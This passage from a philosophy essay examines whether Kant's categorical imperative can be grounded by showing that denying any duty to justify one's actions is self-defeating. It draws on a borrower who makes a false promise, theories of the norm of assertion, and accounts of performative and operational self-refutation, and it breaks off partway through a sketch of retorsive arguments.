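# Can the categorical imperative be grounded by refuting the claim that no one need justify their actions?

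## The categorical imperative and the difficulty of proving it

Immanuel Kant put forward the categorical imperative as the supreme principle of morality in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws, and it applies to them whatever they want. Kant aimed both to find this principle and to establish it, and establishing it has proved far harder. Some philosophers have therefore argued for it indirectly. They start from the claim that no one need justify their actions (the denial, for short) and argue that anyone who asserts it thereby accepts a duty to give reasons. They hope to derive the categorical imperative from that duty. How much such an argument could achieve depends on what the principle contains and what it would mean to ground it.

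### Maxims and imperatives

A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* breaks it into a type of act, the type of circumstance in which the person will do it, and the end they mean to bring about. "I will take the stairs when the lift is full, in order to be on time" is a maxim. Kant calls maxims subjective only in the sense that each is a particular person's principle, whereas a practical law is a principle for every rational being.

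The end is an essential part of a maxim. Christine Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, discusses another commentator's example, a mother whose rule is to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a properly stated maxim, because a low birth weight is not on its face a reason for killing a child. A rule of killing babies who cry a great deal at night, in order to get enough sleep, is a maxim, however horrible. The categorical imperative tests whether a person's reasons are good enough, so the maxim has to state them.

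An imperative is a command of reason to someone who might not follow it. Kant holds that "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, such as God's, which would do the right thing anyway. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they present an action as necessary for some end that the person wills. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equal in this respect, since each set serves its purpose. Advice on how to be happy is also hypothetical. Everyone wants happiness, but no one can say with certainty what would produce it, so Kant classes the rules of prudence as counsels and not, strictly, as commands. A person can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end, as when a poisoner decides not to kill and no longer has any reason to follow the instructions.

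A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end, so no one can escape it by giving up an end. This is also why it is so hard to justify. A hypothetical imperative needs little explanation, because whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs them, the indispensable means within their power. The "ought" is already contained in willing the end. A categorical imperative has no prior end from which to derive the "ought". Kant expresses this by calling the categorical principle synthetic and the hypothetical kind analytic, and by saying that we must know the categorical principle a priori, without relying on experience.

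Experience cannot help prove the categorical imperative, because no example can show that one ever motivated anyone. A merchant who keeps a promise even though it harms him greatly may do so because it is right, or because he fears losing his credit, perhaps without noticing the fear, and an observer cannot rule out that hidden motive.

### The formulas of universal law and of humanity

Kant derives the content of the principle from the idea of a categorical imperative alone. Because such a command doesn't depend on any end, a maxim has nothing to conform to except lawfulness as such. The result is the formula of universal law (4:421, in the standard page numbering of Kant's works): act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. In a variant, he asks people to act as if their maxim were to become a law of nature through their will.

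The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, turns the formula into a procedure. The agent states a maxim and recasts it as a law of nature by which everyone acts as the agent proposes to act in those circumstances. The agent then asks whether the maxim is conceivable in a world with that law and, if so, whether they could rationally will to act on it there. A maxim that fails the first test violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. One that fails only the second violates an imperfect duty, which leaves some latitude about when and how much to do. Kant's example of the latter is a prosperous man who resolves to help nobody. Kant says that a world of such people could exist, but that the man cannot will it because he will sometimes need help himself.

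Most people find the formula of humanity (4:429) easier to accept. It forbids treating humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means; one must always treat it as an end too. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town, but does not wrong the driver if the passenger deals with him on terms he could agree to, such as paying the fare.

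### The borrower's false promise

Kant imagines a man who needs to borrow money and knows he will never be able to repay it. He also knows that no one will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to repay it by a certain date. May he make the promise?

The borrower's maxim is roughly this: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will. He may lose more in trust than he gained in cash if the lie comes out, but Kant grants that it may also pay very well. Whether the plan is prudent is separate from the moral question, which is whether he could will his maxim as a universal law. So he imagines a world in which everyone who feels short of money makes whatever promise is convenient, with no intention of keeping it. Nobody in that world would believe such promises. The borrower's plan depends on getting a loan by promising to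 repay it, but such a promise would no longer get anyone a loan, and it is doubtful whether the words would still amount to a promise.

The contradiction is between the borrower's plan and the world he would have to will along with it. Commentators disagree about what sort of contradiction this is, and Korsgaard sorts their answers into three interpretations. On the logical interpretation, the borrower tries to conceive of a world that both contains and lacks repayment promises. On the practical interpretation, which Korsgaard defends, he wills his purpose and also a world in which his action could not achieve it. On the teleological interpretation, the problem is that his maxim does not fit into a harmonious system of natural purposes.

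The choice between the logical and the practical interpretation makes little difference in the borrower's case, because promising is a practice, and a practice dies out if everyone abuses it. The choice does matter in the case of the mother who kills for the sake of sleep. Killing remains possible however many people kill, so on a purely logical interpretation her maxim is conceivable as a universal law, which is an awkward result for a test of morality.

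John Stuart Mill thought there was no contradiction in any of these cases. He complained that Kant shows only that universal wrongdoing would have consequences no one would choose. Korsgaard answers that this reading leaves the word "contradiction" without a meaning. One could give it a meaning by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences, but the argument would then be circular, since it would assume the connection between rationality and moral goodness that Kant still has to demonstrate. Her point applies to any argument for the categorical imperative, which must not start from a notion of reason that already includes morality.

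The case is simpler under the formula of humanity. The lender agrees to a loan, but the borrower intends never to repay it. The lender cannot share that end, because the scheme depends on his not knowing about it. The borrower therefore uses him merely as a means.

None of this shows that the borrower contradicts himself by lying. His maxim, taken alone, is consistent, and swindlers get their money by acting on maxims like it. Korsgaard insists that a contradiction in the universalized maxim is not a contradiction in the maxim itself. Kant also concedes that a wrongdoer does not will his maxim as a universal law, but wants the opposite to remain the law, with an exception for himself just this once. The borrower needs other people to keep their promises, or nobody would accept his. He could apply the test, agree that his maxim fails it, and still ask why he should care.

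### What it would mean to ground the principle

The borrower's question is old. In her introduction to Himmelmann and Louden's *Why Be Moral?* (2015), Beatrix Himmelmann traces it to the Sophists, who contested moral claims that earlier Greeks had treated as obvious. Socrates and Plato took up the challenge and made it general, holding that people should be able to give an account (*logon didonai*) of what they believe and how they live, and that a life without such examination falls short of a human one. The denial rejects this demand, at least for actions.

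After stating his formula and working through his examples, Kant admits that he is "still not ready to prove a priori" that any categorical imperative exists. He has shown what the principle must be if there is one. He tries to justify it later, in the last part of the *Groundwork* and in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Even there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he does not seem to be writing mainly for someone who doubts that they have any reason to be moral. This matters because philosophers may mean any of four things by "grounding" a moral principle, and an argument can achieve one without achieving the others.

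One task is to explain why the principle is true. An explanation would identify what makes the borrower's lie wrong, whether that is something about rational beings, promises or anything else. It presupposes that the lie is wrong, so even a correct explanation may do nothing to convince someone who doubts that it is. Kant makes a similar distinction when he says that if experience could show us a categorical imperative at work, we would need an account of its possibility only to explain it, not to establish it.

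Proving the principle to a doubter is harder in one respect, because the proof can use only premises the doubter accepts. It may be easier in another, because a proof can convince someone that a claim is true without showing them why.

A philosopher may also try to show that agents are already committed to the principle, whether or not they admit it. This is the aim of constitutivism, as described in Himmelmann and Louden. Constitutivists argue that commitment to moral principles is a condition of being a rational agent at all. If they are right, the borrower has no wholly non-moral standpoint from which to ask his question. But a person can be committed to something false. Someone who believes that all swans are white, and that the bird on the lake is a swan, is committed to its being white, though it may be black. Even if the borrower cannot consistently reject the principle, it takes a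 further argument to show that the principle is true.

The most modest task is to defend the principle against objections, as Korsgaard does in her reply to Mill. If her reply works, Mill's complaint is no longer a reason to give up the formula, but this does not give the borrower a reason to adopt it.

Peter Schaber, another contributor to Himmelmann and Louden, does not separate these so sharply. He argues that the reasons that justify a moral principle are also our reasons for following it, so nobody can sensibly accept the justification and then ask why they should comply. That may be right about someone who accepts the justification, but the borrower has accepted only that his maxim fails a test. He has not yet granted that failing it counts against what he plans to do.

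### The regress of reasons

Suppose a friend tries to convince him of the categorical imperative. She says he should not make the promise because he could not will his maxim as a universal law. He asks why that should stop him. She answers that a reason good enough for one rational being must be good enough for any other in the same position. He asks why he should believe that, and he questions her next reason too. She can keep giving new reasons without end, or return to a claim she has already used (perhaps that it would be wrong for him to make an exception of himself). She can also declare that some premise needs no support, but he will then say that he does not accept it.

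According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this ancient pattern is called Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek sceptic, and rests on the assumption that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs. The German philosopher Hans Albert revived it in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) as the "Münchhausen trilemma", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair. Albert argued that anyone who wants a certain foundation for any claim has to choose between an infinite regress, a circle and an arbitrary halt. Vladimír Havlík's *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita* (2025) places the argument within Albert's disputes with his German contemporaries, above all Karl-Otto Apel, who held that an ultimate grounding is possible.

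Albert meant the trilemma to cover logic and mathematics too, so the problem is not unique to ethics. In practice, though, hardly anyone stands to gain by rejecting the axioms of arithmetic, while the borrower can get a loan by rejecting the categorical imperative. Ethics also has its own version of the problem, which Dieter Birnbacher sets out in Himmelmann and Louden. Answering "Why be moral?" with moral reasons begs the question. Birnbacher contends that answering with non-moral reasons is also circular in a way, because only people who already value morality will be open to them. This second claim looks too strong, since a borrower with no interest in morality might still be persuaded by an argument about his credit rating. But as Kant pointed out, that kind of argument gives him no reason to be honest when he can lie safely.

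The trilemma is an argument against certainty. Albert recommended holding beliefs provisionally and exposing them to criticism; he did not conclude that any belief is as good as any other. A Kantian could do the same, treating the categorical imperative as a principle that has so far survived the objections and seeking no further proof. One can coherently be less than certain of a principle that, if it holds, holds without exception. One can also reject the assumption that every justifying belief needs a further reason, in which case a stopping point need not be arbitrary. But neither reply gives the friend an answer to the borrower, who can reject her starting point.

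An argument from self-defeat is appealing because it starts from what the opponent is doing in opposing it, rather than from a deeper premise that the opponent might not accept. When the lender discovers the truth and demands an explanation, the borrower might reply, instead of making excuses, that no one need justify their actions. If he cannot seriously make that claim without accepting that he owes reasons, then the chain of justification ends at a premise he has supplied himself, and he cannot dismiss it as somebody else's dogma. Of the four undertakings, this comes closest to showing that a person is already committed. At first, though, it would commit him only to giving reasons, which is much less than a duty to act on maxims that everyone could follow.

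## The argument that the denial defeats itself, step by step

"No one need justify their actions" can mean several things, and whether a speaker defeats himself by asserting it depends on which he means.

If the borrower said that no one need justify their actions, he would probably mean that nobody has to explain their actions to anyone else. But he could also mean that no action needs a good reason, whether or not anyone asks for one. Neither claim follows from the other. A voter in a secret ballot doesn't have to explain her vote to anyone, though she may still need a good reason for it. A traveller at a border has to tell the officer why he has come, but he doesn't need a good reason, and "I felt like a holiday" is enough.

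A more radical sceptic claims that no justification is possible, because nothing counts as a good reason for doing one thing rather than another. If true, this would support the denial, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but someone can hold the denial without accepting this claim. For example, people don't need to justify what they eat for breakfast, even though most of them could.

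The borrower may also say the words only to end the conversation, as a politician says "no comment". He has then declined to justify his action without claiming anything that an argument could refute.

### The eight steps

Suppose, though, that he means it. The argument against him runs as follows.

1. The borrower asserts that no one need justify their actions.
2. Asserting something is an action.
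3. Anyone who asserts something in earnest undertakes to back it with reasons.
4. So the borrower accepts that at least one action, his own assertion, needs justifying.
5. So he cannot uphold the denial.
6. So actions need justifying.
7. So they need reasons that are valid for everyone.
8. So the categorical imperative holds.

People who make this kind of argument often take several steps at once. A correspondent asked Stephan Kinsella, who defends a libertarian theory of rights, what is contradictory about claiming that the strong ought to have the right to take whatever they can. Kinsella replied that anyone who engages in peaceful discourse already recognizes equal rights and the principle of universalizability. His reply goes from the act of speaking to roughly step 7 in a single sentence, and a doubter will want to know the steps in between.

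The safest step is the claim that asserting is an action. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, began by contrasting utterances that do something, such as baptizing or congratulating, with utterances that only report how things are. He later gave up the contrast because he noticed that assertions go wrong in the same ways as the other utterances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) gives his example of lying, which is insincere in the same way as a promise the speaker does not intend to keep.

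The borrower could still restrict his denial to actions other than speech. His assertion of the denial would then fall outside it, and the argument would no longer apply to him. But he wronged the lender by making a lying promise, which is speech, so the restricted denial would not cover it.

### Why the denial is consistent

If the denial is true, no action needs justifying. Asserting the denial is an action, so the borrower may do it without justification. To derive a contradiction, his opponents must add that this assertion does need justifying, and they base this on the norm of assertion in step 3. But if people assert things, the denial and the norm cannot both be true. Anyone who has thought the denial through has therefore already rejected the norm, so opponents who simply assume it beg the question. They have to show that the borrower himself relies on it.

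Bardon, in *Performative Transcendental Arguments*, complains that philosophers have confused two ways a claim can defeat itself. Some claims, like "I do not exist", must be false if anyone affirms them. Others might well be true, but if they are, nobody can rationally defend them. One of his examples of the second kind comes from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis: "There are no valid imperatives of right doing." A justified affirmation has to obey some constraints on affirming things, but this claim rules out constraints on every kind of action, including affirmation. Anyone who sincerely affirms it is therefore implicitly committed to its being false, though, as Bardon insists, it does not follow that it is false.

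The denial resembles Lewis's sentence but is weaker. It says that people need not justify what they do, which leaves them free to do so, and a denier may have excellent reasons for believing it. Similarly, a man wearing a hat can consistently say that nobody has to wear one. Only the radical sceptic, who thinks justification impossible, is in the position Bardon describes, because he can have no justification for asserting his view, though it may still be true.

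### What asserting commits a speaker to

The argument now depends on what norm governs assertion. Timothy Williamson started the current debate in 1996 by proposing a single rule: assert something only if you know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on assertion sets out his evidence. It sounds wrong to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", although this could easily be true. It also sounds wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket did not win when your only evidence is the odds, however long they are. Hearers often respond to an assertion with "How do you know that?", which presupposes that the speaker does know.

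Critics think a weaker rule would explain all this equally well. Someone in a café sees that the clock shows 4.35 and tells a friend the time. The clock has been stuck there for days, but it happens to be 4.35. The speaker's belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, yet the answer seems perfectly proper. When Kneer (2017) put cases like this to ordinary speakers, the great majority judged that the person didn't know the assertion was true but could still make it. Earlier experiments by John Turri had favoured the knowledge rule. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) attribute the difference to Turri's wording. They argue that when he asked what the character "should" say, participants thought he was asking what would serve her aims.

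The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the borrower. Williamson's rule requires a speaker to know what he asserts, but not to tell anyone how he came to know it. If the rule holds, it counts against the claim that no action needs good grounds, since assertion would be an action that does, but not against the claim that nobody owes anybody an account. A rule requiring justified belief would have the same effect. The weakest rule proposed is that one should assert only what one believes, and the borrower satisfies it if he believes the denial.

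Robert Brandom's account comes much closer to what step 3 requires. He holds that a speaker who asserts something becomes responsible for justifying it when challenged, and also licenses other people to assert it on his authority. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, describes this responsibility as a requirement to cite some warrant for the claim, neutralize the challenge, or retract the claim. The licence helps explain why a speaker would have this responsibility. If the lender tells his wife that the money is coming back in June and she doubts it, he can refer her to the borrower, who ought then to respond to her doubt.

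This differs from an older idea of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who compared asserting to swearing an affidavit. On his view, the speaker accepts a penalty, if only to his reputation, should the claim prove false. Shapiro argues that this kind of guarantee need not include a duty to give reasons. A man who says he will eat his hat if Smith turns out to be innocent has taken a risk, but when someone asks for his evidence of Smith's guilt, he can answer "Just wait and you'll see." The borrower could stake his reputation on the denial in the same way. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, holds that an asserter is both open to criticism if the claim is false and responsible for showing that it is true if someone legitimately challenges it.

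Philosophers disagree about what makes a challenge legitimate. Brandom recognizes only an incompatible assertion as a challenge, and only from someone with an equal claim to be entitled to it. On this view, the lender could not simply ask "Why?"; he would have to assert that people do need to justify their actions, and have some standing to say so. Marsili finds this too narrow and also allows questions such as "Is that true?" Michael Rescorla accepts any request for justification, and thinks the speaker must then defend the assertion or withdraw it. Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, contrasts Rescorla's position with the view that some assertions need no defence until the challenger offers a reason to doubt them. If that view is correct, the borrower may claim that the denial is one of those assertions and wait for an argument against it.

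### Whether the denier can reject the norm

The borrower might go further and disown the responsibility altogether. John MacFarlane imagines a speaker who admits that her critics have given very good reasons to doubt her claim and that she cannot answer them, but who stands by the claim anyway. We would think her unreasonable, but we would still treat her as having asserted something. MacFarlane suspects that philosophers who say otherwise have generalized from how people argue in seminars.

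Brandom's account can accommodate her as making a "bare assertion", in which she takes on the responsibility to give reasons and then disavows it. Rudy Hiller doubts that this is possible. "I promise to come, but it depends on whether I feel like it" is not a promise, and he thinks that "Sorry, I won't say more, but there is a downsizing coming" should likewise fail to create a duty to give reasons. Shapiro answers that the cases differ because someone who promises must present himself as intending to do the thing, whereas an asserter can take on a responsibility without presenting himself as doing so.

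Shapiro's answer may well rescue Brandom, but it weakens the argument against the denial. If a person can have the responsibility while openly rejecting it, then the borrower's assertion shows at most that he is subject to a norm, not that he accepts anything. A man can likewise be liable for a tax he considers illegitimate. If he says he owes nothing, he may be mistaken, but he does not contradict himself. The argument was supposed to use a premise that the borrower supplied himself, but this premise comes from a theory of assertion that he is free to dispute.

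Some philosophers would side with the borrower, at least in part. Williamson held that the norm of assertion makes an utterance an assertion, just as the rules of chess make something a game of chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports Peter Pagin's objections. Chess players seldom disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers have argued about the norm of assertion for decades by appealing to what sounds odd. The rules of chess must also be in force before anyone can castle; otherwise a person has only moved two pieces of wood. If a norm of assertion is in force because speakers accept it, the borrower is a speaker who does not, and if it applies whatever anyone thinks, he can break it without believing in it. Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that there is any such type of act as assertion for a norm to govern.

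On Williamson's view, an utterance is an assertion because it is subject to the norm, even if it violates that norm. So a borrower who breaks the norm has still asserted the denial, though improperly, and the denial may still be true.

The denier could also claim less by offering his view only as a guess. Marsili compares "Luca kissed Mara" with "I guess that Luca kissed Mara". A speaker who only guesses can answer "Do you really know that?" by saying that he merely thinks it likely. But it is still fair to ask him "What makes you think that?", so a denier who only guesses has not entirely escaped the demand for reasons.

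The best case for the norm appeals to the practice as a whole. Brandom argues that asserters cannot *in general* disavow their responsibility, because nobody could then defend a claim by citing someone else's word for it. This seems right, but it allows exceptions, and the borrower only wants to be an exception. As with promises, he relies on a practice that would collapse if everybody behaved as he does. An opponent could reasonably object to that, but the objection relies on Kant's claim about universal laws, which the argument was meant to establish and cannot yet use.

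### What follows if the norm holds

If the borrower accepts the norm anyway, he agrees that his assertion needs justifying, so he must give up the claim that no action does. This commits him only to the claim that some action needs justifying, not that every action does, and one assertion is a very small sample of what people do. He can amend the denial to say that no one need justify any action except asserting things. He can then consistently give reasons for asserting the amended version, so repeating the argument does not refute it.

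The amendment is more than a trick, because people who assert a claim offer it for others to rely on, which explains why they might owe reasons for it. Tying one's shoes does not invite such reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* treats the norms of assertion, action and belief as separate proposals. Some philosophers, though, derive the norm of assertion from a wider norm on practical reasoning, which would extend the argument from speech to conduct in general. But if the wider norm only requires people to act on what they know, the borrower satisfies it, because he knows that he needs money, that the lender will lend it if he promises to repay, and that he will never repay.

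The move from backing a claim to justifying an action is also flawed. Bronner points out that "justify an assertion" can mean either to make it warranted for someone to assert a thing or to defend the assertion once it has been made. In either sense, the reasons need not bear on whether it was right, all things considered, to speak. Someone who reveals a secret he had agreed to keep may know that what he says is true, and be able to prove it, but still have no justification for saying it. A person who lies to save a life may be justified in saying something he knows is false. The norm makes the borrower answerable for whether the denial is true, but it does not settle whether he ought to be saying it to a man he has just robbed.

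It is often reasonable to challenge a question by asking "What makes you ask?", and a person who has no good answer may have to take the question back. Casey Johnson infers from this that Brandom's account fails to separate assertions from questions and commands. Shapiro replies that no one defends a question by showing that what they asked is true. So defending the act and defending its content are separate tasks, and the norm of assertion concerns the content. *The distinctive “should” of assertability* describes an experiment that points the same way. Participants read a short story, judged whether a character should make an assertion, and rated the assertion for truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Of these ratings, truth best predicted their judgments about whether the character should make the assertion.

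An advocate of the argument can reply that the two tasks overlap. If one may assert only what one has grounds for, then those grounds help to justify the act, at least as an assertion. I think this is right about the norm, but the requirement it creates is limited in kind and can be overridden by others. *Norms of Assertion* observes that everyone in the debate would let a speaker break the norm when someone's life is at stake.

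### The lender tries the argument on the borrower

Suppose a lender discovers that a borrower lied to him and asks the borrower to justify the lie. The borrower replies that he need not justify himself, and confirms that he means this as a true statement. When the lender asks why he should believe it, the borrower answers that no one need justify their actions and that he is no different from anyone else. The lender concludes that the borrower thinks he owes him a reason, because he has just given one. The borrower objects that giving a reason doesn't show that he thinks he owes one, just as offering the lender a cup of tea doesn't show that he thinks he owes him tea.

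The lender tries again. He says that making a claim involves having to defend it or take it back. The borrower takes his claim back and still does not explain about the money. The lender reminds him that he had claimed he would repay it by June. The borrower agrees that he did, says he can't defend that claim, and takes it back too.

The borrower points out that offering a reason does not prove that he owed one, since people also give reasons to be friendly, to win an argument or to pass the time. The lender is right to look for a norm that would make giving a reason obligatory. But the norm he finds, "defend or retract", lets the borrower retract his claim instead of defending it. The borrower does so, which satisfies the norm, and he still has the money.

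Shapiro notes that a speaker who makes claims lightly and withdraws them whenever anyone objects may lose his authority, so that others can no longer defend a claim by citing his word. Marsili would add that the borrower is open to blame for having said something false. But the loss of authority is a loss of credit, and Kant had already granted that the borrower can lose his credit by lying. So far, the duty to give reasons is not categorical, because the borrower can escape it by withdrawing a sentence, much as the poisoner escapes his instructions by deciding not to kill.

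### The steps that still need support

Steps 1 and 2 can stand, provided that the denial covers speech. The others need more than the norms of assertion supply:

- **Step 3, the undertaking to give reasons.** An advocate has to show that asserting creates a duty to answer challenges, and not only a risk of blame for being wrong, and that "Why?" is enough of a challenge.
- **Step 4, the borrower's acceptance.** He has to accept the duty himself, since a norm that merely applies to him is one he can reject. The duty must also concern the act of asserting as well as the truth of what he asserts.
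- **Step 5, the failure of the denial.** Even a real conflict between the denial and the act of asserting it might show only that nobody can defend the denial, which is compatible with its being true.
- **Step 6, from one action to actions in general.** The demand for justification would have to arise from something that lying for money shares with asserting, perhaps from acting as such.
- **Step 7, reasons valid for everyone.** The borrower's reason was that he needed the money. Someone has to explain why a reason that counts for him must also count for the lender.
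- **Step 8, the categorical imperative.** A requirement to have reasons that others can accept would still have to yield Kant's test of willing one's maxim as a universal law.

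## What a performative contradiction shows

Suppose the borrower accepts the norm of assertion, that anyone who asserts something owes reasons for it, and still asserts that no one need justify their actions. Something is wrong with his position, but it is not obvious whether his claim is false or whether it is true and he is in no position to defend it. An assertion can undermine the person who makes it in several ways, and only some of these bear on whether the assertion is true.

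### How a sentence can defeat itself

"It is raining and it is not raining" is a formal contradiction. Its form alone makes it false, no matter who says it or whether anyone does.

"I am not speaking" has nothing wrong with its form, but saying it aloud makes it false. In a 1948 note reprinted in *Reflexivity* (Bartlett 1992), D. J. O'Connor contrasts it with "Churchill is not speaking now", said by someone listening to Churchill's broadcast. That statement is also false, but not because the speaker says it. O'Connor also thought that "I remember nothing at all" could not conceivably be true, since the speaker must at least remember how to use the words. L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1950 that O'Connor had confused the event of uttering something with the proposition uttered. A person who silently thinks "I am not speaking now" thinks something true. Someone could also record "I remember nothing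 at all" on a gramophone and have it played at their funeral, when it might well be true.

"It is raining and I do not believe it" goes wrong in another way. Saying it does not make it false. It is true of someone in a windowless office who hasn't noticed the rain. A colleague could sensibly say this about him, but he cannot sensibly say it himself, because asserting that it is raining presents him as believing it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

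If the lender can show that assertions need justifying without relying on the borrower's acceptance of that norm, the denial is false, and a stranger's comment on the weather refutes it as well as the borrower's own assertion does. If the lender has to rely on that acceptance, the borrower cannot sensibly assert the denial, but it may be true, as with the remark about the rain.

### Mackie and Hintikka

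In *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, Brandon (1982) explains the formal analysis of self-refutation that the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave in 1964. Mackie looks at phrases such as "I am shouting that" or "John knows that", which turn one proposition into another. If I shout that I am shouting nothing, then I am shouting something. Mackie calls this pragmatic self-refutation. I can avoid it by whispering, since only the way I present the claim conflicts with its content.

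In absolute self-refutation, changing how the claim is presented does not help. John, for example, cannot know that he knows nothing. If he knew it, it would be true, so he would know nothing, yet he would also know this one thing. He may still be wholly ignorant, but he can't know that he is. Mackie argues similarly against "Nothing is true". If nothing is true, then it is true that nothing is true, so something is true. Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, objects that a careful supporter of the thesis would not accept the step from "nothing is true" to "it is true that nothing is true". He also borrows an idea from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, who took a proposition to be a particular spoken or written sentence. On that view, if God destroyed every true proposition, no proposition would be true, although nobody could truly say so.

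Mackie's remaining type, operational self-refutation, concerns what people commit themselves to when they coherently assert anything at all. It fits the borrower most closely:

1. Anyone who coherently asserts a claim is committed to owing reasons for it.
2. The borrower asserts that there is no claim for which he owes reasons.
3. So he is committed to owing reasons for that very claim.
4. So he is committed to there being a claim for which he owes reasons, which contradicts what he asserted.

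So he cannot coherently assert it, but that does not show that it is false. Even people who use Mackie's analysis have confused the two. The legal philosopher John Finnis relied on it to argue that no one can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing, and he described operationally self-refuting claims as inevitably false. Brandon corrects him with the example of Descartes, who could never coherently have asserted that he was not thinking. Now that Descartes is dead, it is true that he is not thinking, and other people can coherently say so.

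Jaakko Hintikka had made a related point about Descartes in 1962. He argued that "I think, therefore I am", usually read as an inference from thinking to existing, also works as a performance. A person who tries to think "I do not exist" defeats the attempt by making it, and the thought "I exist" verifies itself in the same way. Bardon points out that Hintikka did not reject the inference, since the performance depends on the principle that whatever thinks exists. The performance gives certainty only to the thinker, and only while he is thinking.

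Brandon also objects that Finnis's claim "Truth is worth pursuing" does not specify whether all truths are worth pursuing or only some. Someone who makes an assertion does seem committed to caring whether what he asserts is true. But Finnis's argument requires him to be committed to caring about the truth of every proposition, and nothing in Mackie's analysis supports that. The argument against the borrower makes the same unsupported move from his one assertion to actions in general.

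### Aristotle's refutation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* mentions a much older argument of this type, Aristotle's defence of the principle of non-contradiction, which says that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. In Book IV (Γ) of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that some people demand a proof of this principle because they lack education. If everything needed a demonstration, there would be an infinite regress and nothing would be demonstrated. He thinks he can still refute someone who rejects the principle, "if our opponent will only say something".

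The opponent only has to say something that means something both to himself and to another person. Aristotle does not ask him to say that anything is or is not the case, because that might seem to assume what is in dispute. Suppose the opponent says "man" and means a two-footed animal. Then whatever is a man must be a two-footed animal, and it cannot at the same time be true that it is not one. If he says that "man" means the same as "not-man", his word has no definite meaning and he has not said anything. Aristotle thinks an opponent who refuses to say anything is no better than a plant, and that it would be absurd to reason with him.

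Aristotle distinguishes this kind of refutation from demonstration proper. Someone who tried to demonstrate the principle might seem to assume it. In a refutation, the other person is responsible for the assumption, because he supplies it by speaking. The lender hopes to get his premise from the borrower in the same way.

This kind of refutation achieves less than a proof. According to Lear (1980), in *Proof by refutation*, Aristotle means to show that nobody can disbelieve the principle of non-contradiction, not to derive it from anything. Lear admits that the details rely on a picture of the world as made up of things with fixed natures, which a sophisticated opponent could reject. But he thinks a simpler point survives, which is that asserting something excludes other possibilities, so a person who asserts a thing and immediately asserts its opposite cancels his first assertion without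 making a second. The opponent can still agree that what he says is false and add that it is also true. Lear therefore takes Aristotle to be addressing the onlookers, who can see that the opponent walks to Megara when he thinks he should, instead of staying where he is, and that he believes the principle whatever he says about it.

Castagnoli thinks other ancient arguments of this kind were also meant to defeat a person in debate rather than to settle whether a thesis was true. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, the sophist Dionysodorus maintains that nobody can say anything false and then challenges Socrates to refute him. Socrates points out that if nobody speaks falsely, refutation is impossible. Dionysodorus has asked for something his own thesis rules out. This is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false, because people can ask for impossible things.

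The borrower is better placed than Aristotle's opponent. Someone who gives up the principle of non-contradiction can no longer say anything definite, including that he has given it up, but the borrower can give up the duty to justify himself and his words still mean what they did before. Aristotle's opponent also shows by walking to Megara that he doesn't believe what he says, whereas the borrower has kept the money and offered no explanation, as one would expect of someone who believes the denial.

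### Kettner's definition

The idea of a performative contradiction now belongs mainly to the tradition of Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who were interested in argument rather than all speech. In *Argumentative Discourse*, Kettner (2017) defines the idea on Apel's behalf. He holds that discourse, to be discourse at all, must aim at agreement based on reasons about claims the participants dispute. A speaker contradicts himself performatively when what he puts forward as valid is inconsistent with something everyone must presuppose for discourse to have this aim. Kettner tests for this by supposing that the speaker is right. If the others could then no longer make sense of his intending to claim validity for what he said, he has contradicted himself performatively.

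In one of Kettner's examples, a participant in an argument makes a claim the borrower might have made, that people may assert whatever they want when they think it will further their interests. Kettner argues that if this were true, everyone would be allowed to assert or deny anything, and trying to convince anyone would no longer make sense. That does not follow, because people who are allowed to lie when it serves their interests may still give honest reasons, and a hearer can check a reason without trusting the person who offers it, as one checks a proof in geometry. Another of his examples is more convincing. A participant claims that argument is nothing but a power game for winning people over, and someone asks why she should believe this. If the participant is right, no reason he gives can convince her by being a good one, so he cannot answer her question.

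By this test, the radical sceptic contradicts himself, but the borrower does not, because he can deny a duty to give reasons and still give good ones. To show that the borrower contradicts himself, Kettner would have to establish that people who argue presuppose this duty as well as a willingness to give reasons. He does believe that arguing has moral presuppositions, but that claim about discourse does not follow from the definition.

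### From "no one can deny it" to "it is true"

Philosophers call an argument retorsive, from the Latin for "turn back", if it turns a doubter's objection against him. A review of Christian Illies's *The Grounds of Ethical Judgement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the general form, where r is the claim at issue:

1. Anyone who asserts not-r is thereby committed to r.
2. So no one can consistently assert not-r.
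3. Either r or not-r is true.
4. Therefore r is true.

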